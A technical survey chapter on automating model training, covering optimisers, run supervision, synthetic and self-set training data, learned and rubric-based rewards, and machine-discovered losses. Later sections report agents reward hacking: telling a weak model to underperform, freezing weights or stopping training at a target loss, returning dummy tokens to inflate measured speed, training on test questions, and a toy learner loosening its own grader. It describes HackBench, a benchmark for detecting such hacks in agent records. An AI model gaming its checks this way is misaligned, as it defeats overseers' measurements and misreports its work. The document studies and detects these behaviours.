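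The large open models whose developers name their optimisers mostly use AdamW or Muon, both designed by people. K2-Horizon used AdamW. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the network and AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and a few smaller parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and Kimi K2 as also trained with Muon, and notes that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

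Muon treats a matrix of parameters as a whole. Any update matrix $M$ has the form $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths, called singular values. Muon approximately replaces $M$ with $UV^{\top}$, which makes every strength 1. A direction that rarely appears in the gradients then gets as large a step as a common one.

Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial that changes each singular value $s$ to

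$$as + bs^3 + cs^5.$$

DeepSeek's version does this ten times. The first eight rounds use the coefficients 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which raise a value of 0.1 to about 0.34 in one round. These coefficients do not make values settle at 1, so the last two rounds use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which leave a value of 1 unchanged. DeepSeek also rescales the result to reuse hyperparameters from AdamW.

### Supervising a large run

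Once a run starts, the parameters are updated automatically, but hardware fails and the loss sometimes jumps. K2-Horizon's software saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps and relaunched the run automatically after a fault. A separate script checked the loss every 30 minutes. If ten steps in a row had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, the script restarted training from the last checkpoint before the jump. The script is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, which someone has to reset if the normal range of the loss changes.

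Restarting did not always help. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run resumed ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked at almost the same place. Going back to step 196,000 solved this, but new spikes soon followed. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past them only after going back to step 200,000.

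The team had deliberately put no limit on such repeats. When training failed repeatedly at one step, the engineers took the checkpoint to be suspect, and one of them decided how far to go back. Over all of pretraining, the largest model was rolled back past its latest checkpoint 40 times. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training. The engineers had little chance to act early, because the size of the gradient gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike.

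Nvidia's engineers also had to find causes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes two occasions when the loss began to climb and did not recover. The first came after about 8 trillion tokens. To save time, the team had started adding up gradients for the output layer in a less precise number format, in which a contribution much smaller than 1% of the running total can vanish. The part of the model that learned to predict tokens further ahead had gradients small enough to be lost this way. Training recovered after the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the more precise format.

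Nvidia's engineers never established the cause of the second failure, at around 16 trillion tokens, and higher precision did not fix it. They found that the model was sending more and more tokens to a few of its specialised subnetworks, and that signals in its early layers had grown erratically, but they could not show that either caused the failure. Lowering the learning rate early, starting from the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens, prevented the failure, so they cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

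An AI agent might learn to choose a rollback distance by trial and error, since replaying the run shows whether the loss gets past the bad step. The decision to cut a run short is harder to evaluate. To learn how much the extra training would have helped, Nvidia would have had to find another way to keep the model stable and pay for the longer run.

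## Training data

Gradient descent fits a model to whatever data the developers supply. Machines can help supply that data by selecting from existing text, writing new examples, or setting new problems for a model to solve. Developers can judge a selection just by training a small model on it. New examples also need to be checked for errors, and a new problem is of little use in reinforcement learning without a way to check whether the model solved it.

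### Selecting existing text

SmolLM3's developers settled on proportions of web text, code and mathematics through trial runs. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced such trials with an update rule. They used the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources whose creators had set the default proportions by rule of thumb. A small reference model trains on those proportions. Another small model then trains with a weight $\alpha_i$ on the loss from each source, and the weight grows fastest where this model lags furthest behind the reference:

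$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i e^{\eta\lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j e^{\eta\lambda_j}}.$$

$\lambda_i$ is the gap between the two models on source $i$, and $\eta$ is a step size. If two sources start with equal weights and have gaps of 0.5 and 0.1, then with $\eta = 1$ their new weights are 0.60 and 0.40. Text that no model can predict gains little weight, because the reference model also predicts it badly. The average weights over the run become the sampling proportions for the large model. This works because increasing a source's weight in the loss has the same average effect as sampling it more often.

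Xie and colleagues trained two models with 280 million parameters to choose the proportions of training data for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on a set of language tests than one trained on the default proportions, and it matched that model's final score after 75,000 training steps rather than 200,000. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. But when the small models had a billion parameters, most of the mixture came from a different web collection, so there may be several good mixtures.

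Many newer methods fit a regression instead. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the one that the Allen Institute for AI used for its open model Olmo 3. It trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a function $\hat f$ that predicts test performance from the proportions $p$, and looks for the mixture with the best prediction:

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \hat f(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{p_i R}{N_i} \le k.$$

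$\hat f$ is a loss, so lower is better. $R$ is the length of the full run in tokens and $N_i$ is the size of source $i$, so the constraint stops the run from repeating any source more than $k$ times. The method uses $3(m+1)$ small runs for $m$ sources, or 195 for 64 sources. Models with 30 million parameters are large enough for these runs, but models with one million parameters ranked mixtures much less reliably.

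The Olmo team kept adding, removing and splitting sources during development, and each change made the old mixture outdated. Olmix keeps the relative proportions of the sources that have not changed and recalculates the rest. Over five such updates, this took 74% fewer small training runs than starting again each time. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the final mixture did 11.6% better on tests than one trained on the sources in proportion to their size.

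A data mixture that works in a small run can fail in a large one. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and wants it to make up 20% of a 10-billion-token run. The run will repeat that text 20 times. A trial one-sixteenth as long, with the same proportions, repeats it only 1.25 times, so it doesn't show the harm from repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Repetition Mismatch* by also cutting the excellent text to one-sixteenth, which restores the 20 repeats. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text in a single short trial differed from the best share in the full run by 85 percentage points without the fix and by 10 with it. However, the fix made predictions worse for the smallest models. Trials at two different lengths achieved similar accuracy without it, but used more tokens.

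Other methods try to avoid small training runs or a fixed data mixture. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes training one model per dataset, then averaging the models' parameters in different proportions to approximate models trained on mixtures. *TiKMiX* (2025) adjusts the mixture during training as which data helps the model most changes, and reports an average gain of 2% on nine benchmarks.

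In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write whole programs for selecting data, rather than just choose proportions. Each program had to pick 2.6% of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, a collection that Nvidia had already filtered. It could use features such as a document's length, repetitiveness, topic and predictability. To score a program, the researchers trained models with 125 million parameters on a sample of the documents it picked, which took about ten minutes. The best of the 1,200 candidates picked a third or a half of their documents at random and favoured fluent, varied text for the rest.

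These programs beat three selection methods designed by people, but random selection from the same pool did about as well. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, random selection gave a loss of 0.7055 bits per byte, against 0.7064 and 0.7065 for the agent's two best programs. One program scored higher than random selection on downstream tests, 0.273 against 0.261, but its three runs differed by about that much. Nvidia's filters had probably removed most of the bad text already, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well an agent could filter raw web pages.

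### Writing new examples

*Self-Instruct*, by Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), showed how a model could write most of its own fine-tuning data. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and an example answer. A program then repeated four steps:

1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and ask for new ones.
2. Have GPT-3 write an input and an answer for each new instruction.
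3. Discard instructions that closely resemble existing ones or mention images, and answers that only repeat the input.
4. Add the rest to the pool.

This produced about 52,000 instructions, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. The model's score on unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations. The filter did not check whether answers were correct, and when one of the researchers examined 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part. The data still helped, probably because GPT-3 had usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text, and a model can learn the form of an answer even from a wrong one.

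Data for teaching reasoning needs a stricter filter. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with questions whose answers are known and about ten worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the program keeps only the attempts that end in the right answer. Where the model fails, the program prompts it again with the correct answer as a hint. The program deletes the hint from any attempt it keeps, as if the model had found the answer unaided. It then fine-tunes the original model on all the kept attempts and uses the result to start the next round.

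This is close to reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. If $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its known answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the model's reasoning and answer, the gradient of the expected number of right answers is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla\log p(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts add nothing, as if the program had deleted them.

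A model with 6 billion parameters answered 72.5% of a set of common-sense questions correctly after training with STaR, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large, scored 73.0% when trained on the answers. The gain on school mathematics was smaller, from 5.8% to 10.7%.

The filter can keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A random guess on a question with five options passes the filter a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more right answers by making the model's attempts more varied, but more of those answers came with faulty reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsense and the model stopped improving.

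SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), scores training examples by how they affect the model. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of implications. It then fine-tunes on the notes and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of notes that led to better answers. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Adding its own notes raised this to 39.7%, and learning to write better notes raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. But each set of notes needs its own small training run, and the model tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

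### Setting new problems

STaR still needs people to supply questions and answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set and solve its problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. To set a problem where the output is hidden, the model writes a program and an input. Python runs the program, which shows that it works and supplies the correct output. Python also checks the solutions.

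The model earns a reward of 1 for solving a problem. Its reward for setting one depends on $\bar r$, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one that it always or never solves earns zero. The model therefore has to set harder problems as it improves to earn the same reward.

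Two 7-billion-parameter models trained this way gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code. On mathematics and programming combined, the method beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems by an average of 1.8 points. Larger models gained more. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, since the models had already learned from human text during pretraining, and people had chosen the three types of problem. The researchers also reported that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying chains of thought.

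In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a model explore a set of tools and then write training tasks that use them, such as changing a customer's flight. Each task has four parts: an instruction, a function that checks the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. A program keeps the task only if the check accepts the solution and rejects all three failures, which removes impossible tasks and checks that accept anything. But the same model writes all four parts, so a task can pass when they all reflect the same misunderstanding.

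Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote 800 tasks this way and trained on its own successful attempts. Its average success rate across four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where the rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, while the rate for airline bookings rose from 2.5% to 4.2%. Unlike in *Absolute Zero*, the copy of the model that set the tasks was not trained.

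In SPICE, by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), a model reads a document, writes a question with an answer taken from the text, and then tries to answer the question without the document. Because the answer comes from outside the model, shared mistakes are less likely and the method extends beyond code. The reward for setting a question is highest when the model answers it correctly about half the time. SPICE reported average gains of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning.

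### An agent that tests its own questions

In *Autodata* (unrelated to Meng and colleagues' system of the same name), Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the job of a data scientist. The agent directs one model to write a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme from a document. A weak model and a strong model attempt the question, and a judge marks their answers. If the question is unsuitable, the agent explains why and asks for another.

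A question on a computer science paper was accepted only if the strong model scored at least 65%, the weak one scored under 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the rejected attempts were too easy. The agent obtained 2,800 questions from about 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of them passed a final quality check.

Training on these questions raised the weak model's score on unseen questions of the same kind from 36.6% to 63.2%. Training on the same number of questions written without the loop raised it to 50.0%. One model, Kimi K2.6, had written the questions, marked the answers during training and graded the test, so part of the gain could reflect its own preferences. The results for law are stronger evidence, because the test was an existing benchmark and GPT-5 graded it as well. Under GPT-5's grading, the weak model scored 44.1% after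 training on the loop's questions and 37.7% after training on ordinary ones. The strong model, about 100 times as large, scored 40.4% without extra training. The loop had made the law questions easier, since the weak model often scored zero on every attempt at the ordinary ones and learned little from them. On an outside science benchmark, the gains were only 1.0 points with the loop's questions and 0.7 with ordinary ones.

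Kulikov and colleagues also automated improvements to the agent. A second agent read records of failed attempts, rewrote the first agent's prompts and kept a rewrite only if it did better on unseen papers. The share of questions that separated the weak model from the strong one rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. The second agent discovered, for example, that marking schemes worked better without negative marks. Some agents engaged in reward hacking by telling the weak model to do badly, so the researchers restricted what the agents could do.

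*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a fixed loop. Each agent saw a task and a record of a target model attempting it, and had to write a new task that exposed the same weaknesses. The target model had to solve the new task in one to four of six attempts. With 45 minutes per task, none of the five agents scored above 0.2 out of 1, mainly because only 15% to 25% of their tasks had the right difficulty. With three hours, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, because it had more time to try drafts on the target model and adjust them. The cost per usable task stayed at about $12. The five agents did not include a Claude or Gemini model, and the study did not test whether training on the tasks improved the target model.

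### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make models worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. The models got worse at predicting real text, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits. The models got only slightly worse when each generation's data included a random 10% of the original articles.

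Sampling error is one cause. If a pattern occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it:

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A model that learned only from this sample might never produce the pattern, in which case every later generation would lack it as well.

Developers don't usually throw away their old data, though. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing each generation's data with adding to it. In a simple linear model, replacement made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded a fixed multiple of its starting value:

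$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots = \tfrac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

The other remedy is to filter the output with an outside check, as STaR and *Absolute Zero* do. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect check could prevent the decline. A filter removes wrong answers but, unlike real data, can't bring back rare patterns that the model has stopped producing.

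### What people still decide

Weston and Foerster call synthetic data a standard building block of frontier models but do not say how much of the training data is synthetic. Some developers have published figures. In its December 2024 report on Phi-4, Microsoft put synthetic data at 40% of the pretraining mixture and rewritten web pages at another 15%. Nvidia said in June 2024 that over 98% of the data used to align Nemotron-4 340B after pretraining was synthetic. These figures are about two years old and cover different stages of training, so they do not show a trend.

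People can make the main choices even when most of the data is synthetic. In *Autodata*, people picked the research papers and court opinions that the questions came from, the skills to teach and the models to use as weak and strong solvers. Luo and colleagues describe data teams that agree on acceptance criteria before they write anything, with experts specifying what a correct result looks like. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that human direction also helps when agents write tasks for testing models. Kulikov and colleagues think that removing people from data creation altogether is unlikely to be desirable, because data matters so much for both capability and safety.

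People also decide what to license. A trial run can show that a collection of books improves a model, but not whether the developer has the right to copy them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

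## Objectives and rewards

The same training data can produce quite different models, depending on the objective. So far "objective" has meant anything that training raises or lowers, but this section distinguishes three levels. The loss is the function of the parameters that gradient descent lowers. The reward is a score for a finished output, such as an answer or a game. The goal is what the developers want, which they rarely write down in full.

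Hugging Face's reinforcement learning experiment with SmolLM3 had a goal, a reward and a loss. The goal was correct and brief answers, but the first reward measured only correctness, so the answers grew long. The loss turned the rewards into parameter changes. Machines now help assign rewards and write losses, but people still set the goal.

### Rewards learned from human choices

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, such as a robot doing a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a neural network to predict their choices. Such a network is a reward model. If it gives clips A and B total rewards of $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

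$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The model predicts a reward for each clip, and the difference between the two rewards determines the probability that a person will prefer the first clip. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices more probable, while reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn the predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They kept comparing new clips throughout training, which stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

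For language models, people compare answers instead of clips, typically tens of thousands of them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human comparisons about harm with a model's. The Anthropic researchers wrote about ten principles in plain language, and the rest went as follows:

1. A helpful model answers a request designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its answer in light of one principle and rewrites it, several times over.
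2. The researchers fine-tune a model on the final versions.
3. This model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning does the rest.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. Part of the gap may come from their instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the reward had missed its goal. Written principles let Bai and colleagues change this without collecting new labels, though they admit choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

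### A model that judges its own answers

A reward model usually stays fixed while the language model improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to answer requests and to judge the answers, so that the judging would improve too. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each out of five using criteria the researchers had written. A program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and repeated the process with the new model.

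| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | Average answer length, relative to first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on the starting examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Second, after one round of self-reward | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Third, after two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

GPT-4 chose the winners, and longer answers tend to get higher marks, so length may explain some of the gain in win rates. The researchers' own judgements in a small blind test showed the same trend. People contributed more to the improvement in judging than the table suggests. Agreement was 65.1% without the examples of judging. Those examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-reward added 3. The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect, as agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6% when the researchers gave the model without judging examples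 a different five-point scale.

Self-rewarding training did not help with mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Training then makes probable answers more probable, which helps if the model already favours the right answer but reinforces the mistake if it favours a wrong one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of its reasoning. Weston and Foerster list the reliability of such self-generated judgements as an open problem.

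### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a verifiable reward can replace the judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model almost entirely this way. A program rewarded correct answers and working code, and gave a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

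$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose four of 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training with these advantages makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

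R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since no reward depended on readability. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. But it used one for general helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek applied this reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

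### Rubrics

Many useful answers have no single correct form but do have features that one can check separately. A rubric lists these features and gives each a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model in medicine and science. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

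A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion that a program can check.

One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria weighted 1.0 each, including the safe dose, three important ones weighted 0.7 each, an optional one weighted 0.3, and a pitfall to avoid weighted 0.9. The weights add up to 5.3, so an answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores $4.3/5.3 = 0.81$. A more successful version of the scoring gave the judge the whole rubric and had it assign a mark out of ten, which avoids fixed weights but makes the mark harder to explain.

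On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, a model trained on marks out of ten scored 23.9%. Training with model-written rubrics raised the score to 32.0%, or to 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics also saw a reference answer. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%. So a model could write rubrics about as well as people could, given a reference answer.

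Later systems automate more of this work. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, add criteria for flaws that rubric missed and remove shallow criteria. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. *EvoRubric* (2026) describes rubrics that change during training as the model's answers change. On HealthBench, training with fixed rubrics gave a score of 38.89 when a model wrote them and 41.83 when experts did. Letting the expert rubrics evolve raised the score to 44.64.

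A model can also learn to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model beat its untrained version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The model had learned to include the points the rubric listed, but its answers became less precise, relevant and concise. Using a stronger judge during training reduced the problem but did not remove it, because even a judge that applied the rubric correctly rewarded these answers.

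*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a tendency to score long answers higher, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Reward hacking happens when training raises $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays the same or falls. One remedy is to hide a random part of the rubric at each training step. Another, from *RubricArmor* (2026), is to find and repair faults in the rubric before training.

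### A language model that writes losses

DiscoRL searched for a loss in the form of a neural network. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write losses as short programs, which people can read. They started from DPO. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer to a request $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage of training. The quantity

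$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

starts at zero and grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. With $z = \beta\rho$, where $\beta$ is a constant, DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which falls as $z$ rises.

GPT-4 saw the code of several known losses, with their scores, and wrote a new one. If it passed some basic tests, a program used it to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters and measured the result on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The score went back to GPT-4, which wrote another loss. After about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues tested the best ones on other tasks and named one of them DiscoPOP:

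$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}, \qquad \tau = 0.05.$$

As $z$ goes from negative to positive, the function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so the formula moves from DPO's loss to an exponential loss.

| Loss | MT-Bench, the outer score | Win rate against GPT-4 in new conversations | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23% | 88.27% |
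| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% | 87.63% |
| DBAQL, another discovered loss | 7.978 | 10.68% | 84.71% |

DiscoPOP did better than DPO at conversation and about as well at summarising. The evidence for an improvement is modest, because each conversation result has a standard error of about one point and because people chose DiscoPOP after seeing the results on these two tasks. The search alone would have picked DBAQL, which had the highest outer score but did worse than DPO on both tasks.

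Around the starting point, DiscoPOP's loss rises as the model moves towards the preferred answer, from 0.79 at $z=-0.1$ to 0.85 at 0 and 0.87 at 0.1. Training therefore begins by pushing the model away from that answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that the loss's irregular shape might help training, but it may also explain why a model they trained to write positive film reviews with $\beta = 0.01$ got stuck writing mostly negative ones. The search had used only $\beta = 0.05$, so the outer score did not penalise a loss for failing at other values.

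*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) tunes a loss on simulated robots and then applies it to language models. The search scores each loss on the robot tasks instead of the final task, but people still have to choose the robot tasks.

### Who scores the score?

The outer score in a search over objectives is itself an objective that someone chose. If the learner can change a score, the score quickly becomes meaningless.

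Suppose a learner answers a share $q$ of its questions correctly, and its grader passes a share $k$ of the wrong answers. Its average reward is

$$R = q + k(1-q).$$

Raising $q$ requires skill, which comes slowly, while $k$ is just a setting, so the learner follows the gradient of $R$ with a step size of 0.01 for $q$ and 0.5 for $k$. The value of $k$ is capped at 1. The learner starts at 20% correct with a strict grader.

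| Step | Share correct, $q$ | Wrong answers passed, $k$ | Reward, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.795 | 0.839 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 1 | 1 |

After three steps the reward is perfect, but the learner still gets 78% of the questions wrong. It will never improve, because the gradient for $q$ is $1-k$, which is now zero. With $k$ fixed at 0, the same learner would get every question right after 80 steps. The same shortcut exists when agents are rewarded for writing tests that other agents fail. In AutoBenchmark, for example, the easiest way to score well is to set impossible tasks.

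A second score, such as agreement with an answer key, could penalise a lenient grader. But someone has to choose the key, and a further check is needed to show that it is right. Rubricon judged its automatic rubrics by comparing them with rubrics from experts. In DiscoPOP's search, GPT-4 both wrote the losses and marked the results, so people needed other tests to find that the winning loss was poor.

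In practice, the chain ends at a measure that people are willing to trust. A second, partly independent measure can show when the first has gone wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring each answer with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. If the first judge's scores rise during training while the second's fall, the model is probably exploiting the first judge. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern. The stronger judge can also be wrong, however, and the paper doesn't treat its scores as the truth.

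An ambitious system would make its own tests stricter as it improved, without being able to make them easier. According to the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, no public system does this yet.

### Finding the hacks

Research agents have more ways to exploit a score than a model that only writes answers, because they can read and run code. Li and colleagues describe two recent cases. In PostTrainBench, agents had to train an assigned base model further. Some built training data around the test questions, and others submitted a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the organisers had to audit the leaderboard again. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw agents freeze the model's weights or stop training the moment the loss reached the target. METR needed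 the contest's human maintainer to separate these fragile gains from real improvements.

HackBench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether language models can find such hacks by reading the record of an agent's work. It has 169 records from 13 machine learning tasks, and each record contains at least one hack. Agents produced the hacks in 41 of them. For the other 128, a model inserted hacking commands into a real record and changed the later output to match. Two other models checked each insertion, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed. In one example, an agent had to make a language model produce text faster, and raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second by returning dummy tokens during the test.

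The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. The model being tested must list the commands that make up the hack. Precision is the share of listed commands that really are hacks, recall is the share of hacks that it lists, and the main score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

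A model that finds the only hack but also lists one command that isn't a hack has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an $F_1$ of 67. The results below are averages over all records, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | $F_1$ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 70 | 73 |
| Muse Wonder | 61 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 55 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 57 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 59 | 55 |
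| GPT-5.5 | 51 | 55 | 58 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 45 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 37 | 33 |

Even the best model missed over a quarter of the hacks in an average record. Every record contains a hack, so the test doesn't measure how often these models would wrongly flag an agent that hadn't hacked. It also doesn't measure how common hacking is, because Li and colleagues inserted most of the hacks. They did so because agents rarely hacked when their instructions clearly forbade it.

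### What checkable rewards leave out

One response to these problems is to automate only what a program can check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and R1-Zero's results in mathematics support this. A model that can only give a final answer has few ways to get the reward other than finding the right number.

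That protection weakens when the model can act on its surroundings. The tasks in HackBench also have automatic scores, but an agent with access to a computer may be able to edit the grader, train on the test data or report only its best attempt. A checkable reward is safer if the agent can't access the grader.

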